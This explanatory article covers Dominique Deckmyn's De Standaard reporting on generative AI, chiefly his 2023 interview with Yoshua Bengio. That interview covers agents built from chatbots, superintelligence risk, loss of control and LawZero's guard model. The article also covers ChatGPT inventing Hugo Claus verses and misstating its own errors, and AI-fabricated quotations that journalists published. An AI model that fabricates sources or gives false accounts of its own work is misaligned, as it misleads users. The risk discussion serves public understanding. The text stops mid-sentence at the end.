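# Dominique Deckmyn's writing in De Standaard on ChatGPT and generative AI

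## Dominique Deckmyn, De Standaard and the texts that can be read

Dominique Deckmyn is a Belgian technology journalist at De Standaard, a Dutch-language daily newspaper read mainly in Flanders, in northern Belgium. He had written about computers for decades when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which answers typed questions in fluent prose, on 30 November 2022. Its success brought generative AI into the general news. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content on request after learning from large collections of examples. In *Ik heb de gevaren van AI niet ernstig genoeg genomen* (2023), Deckmyn interviewed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of the technology, about where it might lead. The title means "I did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough", where "I" refers to Bengio.

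### From the computer press to a newspaper

The fullest account of Deckmyn's career is *Dominique Deckmyn*, an undated, unsigned profile on the networking site me.sh. It is promotional in tone and probably reworks a description that Deckmyn once wrote for professional contacts. Its list of jobs is more useful than its praise.

The earliest entry on that list is a publisher called Computerpress. Deckmyn then worked as a news editor at Riverland Publications and VNU Business Publications, reported on the American market for VNU, and became a senior writer at Computerworld, a trade publication for people who run company computer systems. Between 2000 and 2008 he founded and edited two magazines on the business uses of technology, *Smart Business Strategies* and *IT Professional*, presumably for Minoc Business Press, where he was editor in chief. He began using the web for work in 1993 and reporting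 online in 1998. He has a master's degree from the University of Antwerp and also studied at the Université catholique de Louvain. He draws cartoons as a sideline.

Deckmyn started at De Standaard in management, running De Standaard Online for two years for Corelio, the company that then published the paper. According to the profile, he went back to reporting because that was where his passion lay. If he took the management job directly after the magazines, he returned to reporting around 2010. His work history is weak evidence of how he judges a chatbot, although trade journalists do write for people who are about to spend money and want to know whether a product does what the vendor promises.

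The profile describes Deckmyn as a "former columnist" at De Standaard. This detail matters more than the rest of the profile because a column is the one kind of newspaper text in which journalists set out to give their own opinion. The opinions in an interview belong mostly to the person answering, and a news report should leave out the journalist's opinion. The profile gives no dates for the columns, so they could have ended before ChatGPT was released or well after it. The job title therefore doesn't prove that Deckmyn ever wrote a column about generative AI.

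De Bens, in *Het levensverhaal van een Vlaamse krant*, dates the first issue of De Standaard to 4 December 1918. The newspaper now belongs to Mediahuis, a Belgian group with around 25 titles in several European countries, according to Tobitt in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting*. In a presentation with figures from March 2024, De Standaard reported 115,000 subscribers, of whom 60 per cent, or roughly 69,000, read it digitally on weekdays.

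### Algorithms and ethics before ChatGPT

Deckmyn was writing about the ethics of AI almost four years before ChatGPT existed, often in conversation with Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna. The university's register of publications includes two pieces by Coeckelbergh and Deckmyn. *Als je leven in handen van algoritmes ligt* ("When your life is in the hands of algorithms") appeared in De Standaard in February 2019, and *We moeten durven kiezen voor ethische technologie* ("We must dare to choose ethical technology") is listed for April 2020.

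The register treats both men as authors, but the second text is almost certainly not a joint manifesto. Coeckelbergh lists it among the press appearances on his website, under *in the media*, as an interview with Deckmyn dated 27 April 2020. Flemish newspapers often use a quotation from the interviewee as the headline, as De Standaard did with Bengio, so the "we" who must dare is probably Coeckelbergh's. The ethical technology in the title may well have been software for containing the coronavirus, since Coeckelbergh was giving interviews that spring about the virus and the technology governments were using against it, including one to the rival daily De Morgen a day later.

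Coeckelbergh's list has two more conversations with Deckmyn from these years. On 12 October 2019 Deckmyn and a colleague, Nikolas Vanhecke, published a piece on how society should deal with facial recognition. On 22 April 2021, the day after the European Commission proposed its law on artificial intelligence, Deckmyn interviewed the philosopher about the draft. (An interview on AI ethics for De Standaard, dated 21 February 2019 and without an interviewer's name, is probably the piece about algorithms in the university's register.)

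That makes four pieces in a little over two years, on algorithms, surveillance, ethics and regulation. They are good evidence of what interested Deckmyn, or at least him and his editors, but not of what he thought, because the views in them are mainly Coeckelbergh's. In 2023, after chatbots arrived, Coeckelbergh discussed them with Roland Legrand of the business daily De Tijd and gave interviews to two reporters from De Morgen. His next listed conversation with Deckmyn was not until August 2025.

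The technology had changed in the meantime. Facial recognition systems compare a picture with stored pictures and report whether they match, while the systems that made news from late 2022 generate text.

### How a language model writes, and why it makes things up

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Deckmyn described such networks to newspaper readers as computer programs inspired by how brain cells work.

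Given the unfinished sentence "The last train from Ghent to Antwerp leaves at", the program first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The network then combines these lists, weighing every token against the others, so that "last" and "train" both affect the prediction. The output is a probability for each token in the vocabulary. To use invented figures, "23" might get 40 per cent, "22" 25 per cent and "banana" practically nothing. The program picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation for the next token, many hundreds of times for a page of text.

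In symbols, the probability of a text of *n* tokens is a product of such steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Training uses the same quantities. The network receives a passage written by a person and assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually came next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is tiny. It changes the adjustable values slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to the next token. Over an enormous amount of text, the network learns spelling and grammar. It also learns many facts, since predicting sentences about France is easier with the information that Paris is its capital. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on people's judgments of which replies are better. Without this second stage, the model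 might answer a question about trains with more questions about trains.

The model does not look up a timetable at any point in this procedure. If the departure time occurred often in the training text, the model will probably reproduce it. If it occurred only once, or the railway has changed it since, the model still has to put something after "leaves at", normally a time, so it may produce a plausible but wrong one, such as "23.14". This is a hallucination, a false statement or invented source that a language model presents as fact. The error is hard to catch because the sentence reads the same with the wrong time as with the right one. The second stage of training can make hallucinations more common if the people or programs that score the answers give more credit for a lucky guess than for "I don't know".

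Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The model then predicts from text that includes the real timetable, which makes a correct time far more likely. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the Bengio interview, Deckmyn wrote in his own narration that systems like ChatGPT constantly invented facts. Two years later, Schaevers found in *“AI mag niet liegen in naam van Claus”, maar doet het wel* (2025) that ChatGPT was still attributing its own verses to the Flemish writer Hugo Claus.

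A chatbot stops once it has answered, and the traveller reads "23.14" and decides what to do. If the traveller instead types "get me home to Antwerp tonight" into a system that can also operate other programs, the language model produces a first step, perhaps a request to the railway's website. A surrounding program carries out the request and pastes the result back into the text. The model then predicts a sensible next step from everything so far, and the loop repeats until the ticket is paid for. A system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal in this way is called an agent. It relies on the same underlying prediction as the chatbot, but adds the loop and access to other programs.

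A hallucination can do more harm when an agent acts on it. A departure time invented by a chatbot does no harm if the traveller checks it, but an agent may already have used it to buy a ticket. The agent's later steps will then build on the mistake unless something in the process catches it.

Newspaper readers met the idea in the spring of 2023 through AutoGPT, a program that ran OpenAI's models in such a loop. Writing for the broadcaster Euronews, Palmer (2023) made the same contrast with ChatGPT in *Make some room ChatGPT. Rival AI chatbot AutoGPT has landed*, noting that AutoGPT needed barely any human input. The headline still called it a chatbot, which shows how unsettled the vocabulary was. Deckmyn made the distinction clearer that summer in a question to Bengio, where he described AutoGPT as turning ChatGPT into a kind of assistant that acts autonomously.

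The last term, superintelligence, refers to AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Superintelligence describes how capable a system is, whereas "agent" describes what it does with its capability, so a system can be one without being the other. AutoGPT was a fairly clumsy agent, while a superintelligent system could in principle only answer questions.

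### The pieces since November 2022

Two articles from the ChatGPT years carry Deckmyn's name in the open record, and both are interviews.

The first is the conversation with Bengio, which De Standaard published on 1 July 2023. It opened "Zieners" ("Seers"), a series in which the paper looked to far-sighted thinkers for guidance. The philosopher of science Vinciane Despret followed a week later. The full text is free to read on the website Rijke Teksten, which reproduces it with the publisher's permission.

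The second is an interview with Coeckelbergh, dated 23 August 2025. He gives the date, newspaper and interviewer, but no title or subject. It is reasonable to guess that AI came up, but there is no basis for saying more about the content.

The Bengio interview links to a third article, about AutoGPT, which De Standaard put online on 21 April 2023. The link shows no author. Deckmyn, the paper's technology journalist, may have written it, but a colleague may have done so instead, so the article cannot be used as evidence of Deckmyn's views.

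None of Deckmyn's columns or news reports from these years is freely available, mainly because De Standaard depends largely on subscriptions and keeps most of its journalism for subscribers. Copies elsewhere are rare, partly because anyone who wants to reuse an article may need permission. For the Bengio interview, a notice under the text requires specific permission from License2Publish, the company that manages those rights. PressReader, through which many public libraries offer newspapers, has a catalogue page for the 15 December 2023 edition of De Standaard, but it lists headlines without bylines. One headline is about the number of online gamblers more than doubling in five years. This could be a technology story or a public health story, so the author can't be identified from the headline alone.

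Non-subscribers can therefore read very little of Deckmyn's work. A reporter who wrote two pieces a week, a modest rate for a daily, would have written about 400 between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2026. One complete article out of 400 is a quarter of one per cent. The real total may be half or double that, but the share would still be below one per cent.

The sample is also skewed towards interviews. Most of the known pieces turned up in the lists professors keep of interviews they give, or in the university registers that record them. Nobody keeps a comparable public list of a reporter's news stories or columns. Interviews would therefore dominate the open record even if Deckmyn had written a column every week, so the absence of columns is only very weak evidence that there were none.

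An interview gives some evidence of the interviewer's own views. Deckmyn chose his questions, wrote the passages between the answers, and decided which terms to explain and how. Those passages are his own statements to readers, including the remark that ChatGPT constantly invents facts. His questions are harder to use as evidence, because a good interviewer will put a position he rejects in order to hear the reply. When Deckmyn asks Bengio whether AutoGPT is dangerous, he could equally be worried or sceptical.

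## Capability, hype and danger: the 2023 interview with Yoshua Bengio and what followed

In June 2023, shortly before De Standaard published the conversation with Bengio, Deckmyn gave his own views on AI in an interview with De Journalist (2023), the magazine of the Flemish association of journalists. He mentioned his column, De Technocraat ("The Technocrat"), in the present tense, so he was still a columnist half a year after the release of ChatGPT.

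### Deckmyn's own view in June 2023

Deckmyn thought he was watching a historic turning point. He told De Journalist that the last comparable jump in productivity came with the rise of the internet. The smartphone, he said, had mainly changed people's private lives, whereas generative AI would affect all office work. He said he had always been fairly optimistic about technology and expected more winners than losers this time too. He offered no figures for this, and it seems to be a hunch based on having seen the web arrive.

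He was less optimistic about the short term, where he saw a great danger of errors. He expected hackers and troll farms to work faster and on a larger scale with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. He added that faking pictures was now easier than with Photoshop. This is his only comment on AI images that is free to read.

His most concrete evidence about capability came from a colleague who got an AI system to write a column in Deckmyn's style. Whole paragraphs turned out to come from an opinion piece on CNN's website, which Deckmyn called plain plagiarism. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how hard it can be to tell skilful imitation from copying. Deckmyn explained more generally that a language model remains a statistical machine that reproduces patterns from texts and has no opinion of its own, though it can simulate one.

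That is a fair description of the mechanism, but it leaves open how capable a statistical machine can become. Deckmyn found the acceleration breathtaking and frightening, but the "existential problem" he spoke of was the survival of the news business. Superintelligence did not come up, perhaps because his interviewers were writing for journalists.

### What Bengio had not expected

Bengio had helped invent the technology that now frightened him. Deckmyn explained that Bengio had begun training neural networks on text some twenty years earlier, with very small networks and very little text. In 2014 his university group added an attention mechanism, which helps a model take context into account. It worked slightly better than the existing systems, and Bengio was not especially impressed. Then Google built a larger network along the same lines and trained it on more data, with astonishing results.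 Bengio said the method barely needed changing. Researchers made the networks bigger and trained them for longer on more text, and the networks kept improving.

Deckmyn asked Bengio what he had failed to see coming. Bengio had assumed that even with so much training data the systems would fail on new questions, but they mostly didn't. Tricking them into mistakes was still possible but now took real effort, and many people would have got the same questions wrong. He concluded that machines had passed the Turing test, meaning that someone exchanging typed messages can no longer tell a person from a machine.

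Deckmyn immediately asked whether Bengio really thought a system like ChatGPT would pass the Turing test. Bengio replied that it hadn't officially happened, but that people were seeing it in practice. His claim rested on impressions, but Jones and Bergen (2025) later ran a formal test, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then tried to pick out the person. When the program was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, they chose it 73 per cent of the time.

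The point about new questions has held up even better. Vincent Ginis, who studies AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and his colleagues Algaba and Verbeken wrote in De Standaard that language models now scored almost perfectly on nearly every test. Their article was titled *Hoe gaan we om met technologie die ons intellectueel voorbijstreeft* ("How do we deal with technology that surpasses us intellectually"). Academics around the world had therefore compiled Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions that the models of the day could not answer. When Phan and colleagues presented the exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but tools alone don't explain a gap of that size.

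Bengio said developers could reduce hallucinations and that many people were working on it. Perhaps they would solve all the known problems in three to five years, he said, "and that is what worries me". He acknowledged that something fundamental might still be missing, which would be good news because it would give society more time to adapt.

The period he named, three to five years from the interview, runs from July 2026 to July 2028, so it has begun but is far from over. Invented facts had not disappeared by 2025, as the false Claus verses showed.

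### From answering to acting

The most searching exchange in the interview is about AutoGPT. Just before it, Bengio had proposed making AI safe by training systems that have no agency. Deckmyn or an editor explained "agency" in brackets as the ability to take initiative. Such systems would have no goal or plan of their own, but would try to understand how the world works and use that knowledge to help people answer questions.

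Deckmyn objected that GPT-4 had seemed to be exactly that kind of system until AutoGPT came along. Bengio agreed, and explained why it was so easy to turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. An agent needs the answer to one question, which is what available action will help it reach its goal. It then takes that action.

The argument fits in one line:

a* = arg max P(G | a)

Here *a* is a possible action, and P(G | a) is the probability of reaching goal G after taking it. "Arg max" means "the action for which this probability is highest", and a* is that action.

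Suppose someone who wants to sell a bicycle by Saturday asks a chatbot to rate three options, and it gives an online advertisement a 60 per cent chance of success, a call to a dealer 30 per cent, and waiting for a neighbour to ask 5 per cent. So far the chatbot has only answered a question, and the owner can ignore the answer. If a programmer then adds a few lines of code, a loop like the one that bought the train ticket, the program places the advertisement itself. The model and the code together are then an agent, even though the model still has no desire to sell bicycles.

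The history of AutoGPT supports Bengio's claim that the step is simple. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a gaming and software company, released AutoGPT on 30 March. His program broke a large goal into smaller tasks and worked through them.

The press got excited almost as quickly. By mid-April Palmer was telling Euronews readers that the world might be on the brink of an "Artificial Intelligence Revolution". Deckmyn asked Bengio whether AutoGPT was dangerous. Bengio said it was not dangerous as it stood, because nobody had put much work into it yet and ChatGPT was not that clever. He said it could become dangerous with a model one step better than GPT-4, "GPT-5 or something".

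Bengio didn't say why one step would matter so much, but simple arithmetic suggests a reason. If a task has twenty steps that must all succeed, and errors occur independently, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete the task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the probability rises to about 82 per cent. A modest improvement in the model can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, at harmful tasks as well as useful ones.

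OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the scores on Humanity's Last Exam indicate how much models have improved since. Bengio's reassurance was about a hastily built program running on the models of early 2023, and it does not extend to the agents of December 2026, whose models are well past the point where he expected danger to begin.

His argument also points to a weakness in his own remedy. If a few lines of code can turn a machine that answers questions well into an agent, then an AI without goals stays safe only as long as nobody adds those lines. Bengio seems to have known this, because earlier in the interview he said that anyone who knows how to build safe AI also knows how to build dangerous AI, and that preventing them from doing so is a political problem rather than a technical one.

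He has nevertheless kept working on the technical part. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. One intended use is as a guard that would estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. This role is more useful than answering questions because it also offers some protection against agents that other people build, though the people running those agents would have to install the guard.

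### Five to twenty years

Deckmyn brought up two kinds of disagreement with Bengio's alarm. The first came from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Deckmyn said LeCun considered it pointless to worry about superintelligence because it was still very far off.

Bengio did not accept that description. As he understood it, LeCun agreed that research was heading towards machines smarter than people and that this would take less than a century, though LeCun might expect it a little later than he did. Bengio said their real difference was that LeCun trusted people to solve the problem when it arrived. Asked whether he shared that trust, Bengio answered that the stakes were far too high not to be as careful as possible.

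This answer is better than it may look because it doesn't require LeCun to be wrong. Someone can think that engineers will probably find a solution in time and still want precautions if the remaining risk is a catastrophe. But the answer includes no estimate of that risk or of what the precautions would cost. LeCun was not there to reply, so readers had to choose between two second-hand versions of his position.

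The second disagreement was about when superintelligence might arrive. Bengio confirmed that he now thought it could exist within ten years. Deckmyn countered that other researchers saw too many unsolved problems and expected it to take much longer. "Absolutely," said Bengio, adding that a year earlier he would have said 20 to 100 years himself, but that his estimate was now 5 to 20.

Counted from mid-2022, his old range ran from 2042 to 2122. The new one, counted from mid-2023, runs from 2028 to 2043, so the two overlap by about a year. Such a large revision suggests that the earlier range was a weak guess, and it gives some reason not to rely too heavily on the later one. He attributed his change of mind to getting to know ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to talking with colleagues, and mentioned no formal forecasting method.

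The new range doesn't begin until July 2028, so it is too early to call it right or wrong. Some industry leaders have since named earlier dates. In his article on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Ginis reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had told President Trump to expect artificial general intelligence during his term, which ends in January 2029. The term roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, predicted superintelligence by 2027 at the latest. Both men's companies depend on investors believing in rapid progress, which is a reason for caution. But the rise in test scores since 2023 makes the early end of Bengio's range look much less far-fetched than it did when Deckmyn questioned it.

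Bengio used an analogy to explain why greater intelligence could be dangerous. In the past few centuries, he said, people have driven about a thousand species to extinction because the animals stood between them and more land or money, not because they wanted those species dead. Machines would have a further advantage, because they can copy their code and current state and are in that sense immortal. For this reason he now considered it a mistake to build machines that closely resemble humans, although he had spent his career taking inspiration from human intelligence.

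The analogy shows that harm does not require hatred, but it is weaker on motive, because people want land and money for reasons that a machine need not share. The comparison holds only for a machine that pursues some goal of its own with similar persistence. Bengio did not want to rule out superintelligence for ever. He told Deckmyn that it might help with disease, climate change and poverty if people could reach it safely.

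### Altman, the pause and the law

In 2023, several leaders of the AI industry were saying that their products carried great dangers and that governments should regulate them. Deckmyn asked how sincere Altman was. Bengio said he didn't know him well enough to judge. Altman seemed sincere to him, but he found it not very coherent to call for regulation and then declare European law impossible to comply with. Deckmyn then asked whether OpenAI had been irresponsible to bring the technology to market first. Bengio thought the company had started out with a strong intention to deal with the risks. He had read that commercial pressure might have weakened that intention, but could not say for certain.

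In March 2023 Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI systems. Asked whether a pause would help, he said, "Yes, but it won't happen." He had known that before the letter came out, but valued it for starting a discussion. He was right that the leading companies would carry on. By the autumn of 2026, however, the industry's chief executives were themselves arguing for a slower AI race, according to Walraven (2026), in *Doemdenkbeelden domineren niet zomaar AI-debat*, and then visited the White House to make vague agreements about regulating themselves.

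Bengio was also sceptical of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which was still in draft. He feared it was too cumbersome for such a fast-changing technology. He wanted a regulator that could update its rules quickly when new dangers appeared, and he pointed with some approval to a Canadian bill that divided the work flexibly between the law and the regulator. He added that both texts predated ChatGPT and the debate about losing control.

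This was only partly fair to the AI Act. European legislators had already begun to adapt the draft, and Deckmyn told De Journalist that same June that it would require makers of language models to disclose the copyrighted texts they used without permission. The act took effect in August 2024, with obligations that phase in over several years. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025.

An EU package called the Digital Omnibus then changed several of the original deadlines. In August 2026 *brAInfood*, a guide from Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, a Flemish knowledge centre on data and society, set out the new calendar for organisations. More than five years after the Commission's proposal, companies thus needed a new chart to see which duty applied when, which fits Bengio's complaint about a cumbersome instrument. The new deadlines do not show that the law can respond to new dangers, since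 changing a deadline is much simpler than writing a rule for a risk nobody foresaw.

Deckmyn's last objection was that anyone could already download open-source AI models and develop them further, and surely nobody could stop that any more. Bengio replied that the current systems were still too stupid to be really dangerous. People could use them for disinformation, he said, but the great dangers were some years away, so governments still had time.

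That answer concerns the models of 2023. Deckmyn's point that nobody can take a model back once people have copied it applies equally to the stronger models released since, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published for anyone to download in January 2025. Bengio's answer therefore works only if governments act before somebody releases a dangerous model, and he admitted that a country that slows down cannot make others do the same. He agreed with LeCun that people would probably need AI systems to defend themselves against rogue ones, and compared the situation to nuclear weapons.

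### Two Flemish arguments about danger

After the Paris summit, Ginis wrote in De Standaard about the same problem of rivalry between countries. He said nobody at the summit was concerned with the dangers of AI, and it reminded him of *Don't Look Up*, a film in which the world ignores an approaching catastrophe because of political and economic interests. Governments had discussed fundamental risks at the British summit in 2023, but in Paris they discussed who would own the technology and who was ahead.

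His best reason for alarm is about incentives. No country can deal alone with mass unemployment caused by AI or stop every other country from building a dangerous system, so the risks call for cooperation. But once governments regard AI companies as national assets, they have reasons to compete instead, and to accept less transparency and regulation at home. Scientists make this easier by disagreeing, because politicians can side with whichever camp is most convenient. Some scientists fear criminals and authoritarian regimes, others fear autonomous agents or sheer intelligence, and sceptics underestimate the current models.

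The claim that nobody cared goes too far, because Ginis himself writes that all these groups seemed well represented in Paris. Bengio had chaired an international scientific report on AI safety in preparation for the summit. The experts were talking about danger, and Ginis's actual complaint is that governments took no concrete action.

In a November 2026 article for Apache, a Flemish investigative journalism site, Walraven argues that the focus on hypothetical risks leads to a different kind of neglect, because people lose sight of the damage AI is already doing. The title means roughly "Visions of doom don't dominate the AI debate for nothing". His strongest point is about the order of events. First an insider predicts the apocalypse, then chief executives call for a slowdown, and finally the same executives get to make vague agreements about self-regulation. If fear of future AI leads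 to promises that nobody can enforce, it does little for the people AI harms today.

This is the suspicion behind Deckmyn's question about Altman's sincerity, and it deserves to be taken seriously. But a warning can suit a company and still be true. Walraven also writes that AI scientists say there is no need to fear a superintelligence that escapes human control and exterminates humanity. Some do say so, but Bengio, whom Deckmyn introduced as the most cited scientist in the world in 2022, told De Standaard that people might be creating a new species that threatened their survival.

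## Journalism, education and work in Flanders

Deckmyn's only freely available comments on newsrooms and jobs are his remarks to De Journalist in June 2023, when he was optimistic about work in general but worried about the news business. Nothing he has said or written about education is freely available. Others have since produced a fair amount of evidence on all three subjects, some of it published in De Standaard.

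### Invented verses and invented quotations

The imitation Deckmyn column reused real text without naming its author. Two years later, Schaevers, the biographer of Hugo Claus, encountered invented text attributed to a real author.

Schaevers was speaking about Claus at a dinner in Limburg when a local poetry lover read out a poem from the menu, supposedly from *De Oostakkerse gedichten*, Claus's most famous collection. Schaevers knew at once that it was fake. The man later confirmed by email that he had asked ChatGPT for the finest verses in the book.

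Schaevers then asked ChatGPT for a poem himself and got one that began "My mother is a cow", which the program described as the symbolic heart of the collection. When he objected, it generated an apology and, for comparison, a "real" passage from the opening poem, which was also fake. Its next explanation was copyright, which hardly justified inventing a poem instead of withholding one. Eventually ChatGPT drafted a five-point manifesto on literary honesty that ruled out presenting fiction as fact, but it continued to produce fake Claus texts afterwards. De Standaard printed the exchange on 30 August 2025.

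Schaevers tested one program on one book and didn't count how often it failed. Poems under copyright are also a hard case, since they may be rare in the training text. The gap between the manifesto and the next poem is more revealing. Rules about honest quotation are common in training text, so a model can state them perfectly and still lack the verses it would need to follow them. For the same reason, its account of its own mistakes deserves little weight. ChatGPT told Schaevers that the model usually "knows" internally when something is invented, but it generated that claim by the same procedure as the cow.

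In March 2026 Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of De Standaard, for publishing AI-generated quotations. He ran De Standaard from 1999 to 2010 and the Dutch daily NRC until 2019, then moved to the Irish branch of Mediahuis, according to The Irish Times (2026). Deckmyn probably joined De Standaard towards the end of Vandermeersch's editorship there. In October 2025 Vandermeersch became the company's "Journalism and Society" fellow and wrote a newsletter about the profession. NRC reporters found fake quotations in 15 of the newsletter's 53 instalments, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026). Desmarais (2026) reported the same figures in the Euronews article *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*.

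Vandermeersch admitted the error, writing "I was not cautious enough", according to The Brussels Times' *Former De Standaard editor-in-chief suspended for using AI quotes*, which lists ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google among the tools he used for drafting. He had relied on summaries by language models, "trusting they were accurate", according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*.

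A false quotation is easy to miss in a summary because the writer knows that the underlying report exists, and the gist may well be right. The only real way to check is to open the original and look for the words, which uses up some of the time the summary saved. Vandermeersch was publishing about two pieces a week.

A writer from the Tow Center, which studies digital journalism at Columbia University, was surprised that someone so senior had made such errors, but not that the fake quotations had appeared. In the Columbia Journalism Review, the writer called such errors a growing menace and said that Tow researchers had identified the underlying citation problem a year earlier.

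In November, van den Broeck reported in Apache that the French-language daily Le Soir had quietly parted with a journalist over "dozens" of articles written with unauthorised use of AI (*Le Soir betrapt journalist op ongeoorloofd gebruik van AI*, 2026). Le Soir removed the articles from its website. Unauthorised use doesn't necessarily involve invented content, so this may be a different offence from Vandermeersch's. Each case concerns one writer who was caught, so neither shows how common the practice is.

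### Fewer people in the newsroom?

The Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) held a debate on AI and journalism on 21 March, probably in 2024, with speakers from De Standaard and other Flemish media. One of them, Elisa Hulstaert of the weekly Knack, said in a VUB interview beforehand, "We will always need people. Just fewer of them, I fear."

Her reasons came from her own work. Transcription software had turned an interview of more than two hours into 41 pages of text in ten minutes. Knack translated foreign articles with ChatGPT and had a person check them, and image generators were saving money on some illustrations. But she warned publishers not to expect transcription software to make finishing an article twice as fast, because someone still has to find the structure in what people said. She also wrote down figures during the interview, since the software easily gets them wrong.

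Suppose an interview takes sixteen hours from preparation to final text, including four for transcription. If software eliminated the transcription time, the other twelve hours would remain, so the same staff could produce at most a third more interviews, or three people could do the work of four. The publisher decides whether to use the time saved to produce more journalism or to employ fewer journalists.

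Flemish publishers have organised themselves to find such savings. Researchers interviewed 21 people for a report on AI in newsrooms on journalist.be (2025), the site of the Flemish association of journalists. Seven of the interviewees worked in AI and innovation departments, often serving several titles at once. Mediahuis has been trying out AI agents for "first-line" news reporting, the subject of Tobitt's article.

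*Ontslagronde Mediahuis tref 35 werknemers* (Helt, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that about 35 employees would leave Mediahuis's Belgian titles under a "transformation plan". De Standaard would lose the equivalent of 2.8 full-time jobs. The journalists' association disagrees with the cuts. The cuts fit Hulstaert's prediction but don't confirm it, because newspapers were already struggling with falling circulation and advertising income.

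### Universities and schools

In a 2025 interview with VUB, Ginis recalled that professors had told him two years earlier about trying to set assignments that ChatGPT couldn't do. He assumed that the program would manage them within months, and it did.

Jan Danckaert, the rector of VUB, described the same speed in a podcast in the summer of 2026. He said anyone who had tried AI six months earlier and been disappointed should try again, because "the progress has been enormous". That is only an impression, but his university has acted on it. VUB says it used AI to analyse around 4,000 course components, partly to identify forms of assessment that may no longer be "AI-proof". If the tools improve as quickly as Danckaert thinks, the university will need to repeat this analysis regularly, because assignments that are safe now may not be safe six months later. Supervised exams without a computer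 will remain safe.

VUB is also exploring AI for student appeals. Danckaert's condition is that a human must make the final judgement. Someone could formally meet that condition by just signing the software's recommendation, so it protects students only if the person deciding has the time to read the file and disagree with the software.

Punishing students who hand in AI text is difficult. Frederik Marain, who teaches journalism at VUB, pointed out in the same VUB article as Hulstaert that detection tools never give certainty. In a hypothetical set of 200 essays, 40 come from a chatbot. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the honest ones would flag 36 chatbot essays and 8 honest ones, so nearly one accusation in five would be false. Marain prefers to agree on responsible use with his students, course by course. He wants them to write the article themselves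 first and then ask ChatGPT for comments.

The order matters because students who reverse it skip the learning process. Van Vlasselaer's seminar slides, *Goed onderwijs is geen prompt* ("Good education is not a prompt"), describe pupils in "passenger mode", who take part without being involved. With generative AI, they can finish a book review quickly without learning from the work. Better tools make this problem worse, because the teacher sees a better review and has less reason to suspect that the pupil learned nothing.

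Brys, who has a doctorate in AI, argued more strictly in De Standaard that universities should consider keeping AI at a distance until better alternatives exist. A university can do that in its own teaching and marking, but it can't keep students from using AI in their rooms. Members of the Flemish Parliament instead want to prepare students at every level to work with AI agents, with an emphasis on judging the output critically. Marain's method suggests that the two aims are compatible, since a student who has already written an article can better judge a machine's version.

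### Who gets hired

The parliamentary proposal is part of concept note 786, a non-binding set of ideas for new rules that five members tabled on 1 April 2026. De Roo, Van Rompuy and colleagues (2026), in *over economische groei en een toekomstbestendige arbeidsmarkt met artificiële intelligentie*, start from a 2021 forecast that now looks outdated. The Social and Economic Council of Flanders expected AI to take over mainly routine work, and the prevailing view was that a higher degree offered the best protection. The members now warn that graduates are at risk, especially beginners.

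Their main evidence comes from the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in 2025 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to a comparison group. If employment in both groups starts at 100 and the comparison group rises to 105, a relative fall of 16 per cent puts the young workers at about 88.

Hosseini and Lichtinger analysed almost 62 million CVs, along with job advertisements, from 2015 to 2025. From early 2023, companies that had adopted AI employed fewer juniors and more seniors. The number of juniors fell mainly because these companies stopped hiring beginners, not because they dismissed staff. The proposed explanation is that AI can do the simple tasks of a first job, while experienced staff know enough to direct it and check the results.

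The cause is open to doubt, because companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. American firms can also behave differently from Flemish ones. The High Council for Employment concluded in 2026 that AI's impact on the Belgian labour market would remain limited, though young people in exposed occupations might find it harder to get work. De Roo and colleagues report both the American and Belgian findings but base their argument mainly on the American ones. Flemish companies are catching up fast. In 2025, 58.8 per cent knowingly used at least one AI technology, up from 32.1 per cent in 2023.

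This evidence best supports the proposal for a labour-market barometer that would quickly detect changes for beginners. A hiring freeze does not show up in dismissal figures, so a government that watches only redundancies would notice it late. The members also want the public employment service to concentrate on beginners in administration, software and customer service, and to encourage employers to offer good traineeships. The traineeships address the problem that every company will need experienced people in ten years, but each can save money now by letting a competitor train them.

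In his VUB interview, Ginis suggested a way to tell which occupations have most to fear, which is to ask whether anyone would want all the extra output. A baker who can bake a hundred times more bread will struggle to sell it, because people only eat so much. He said the same partly applies to journalists, since there will be far more content but readers' time is limited.

The argument comes down to a ratio:

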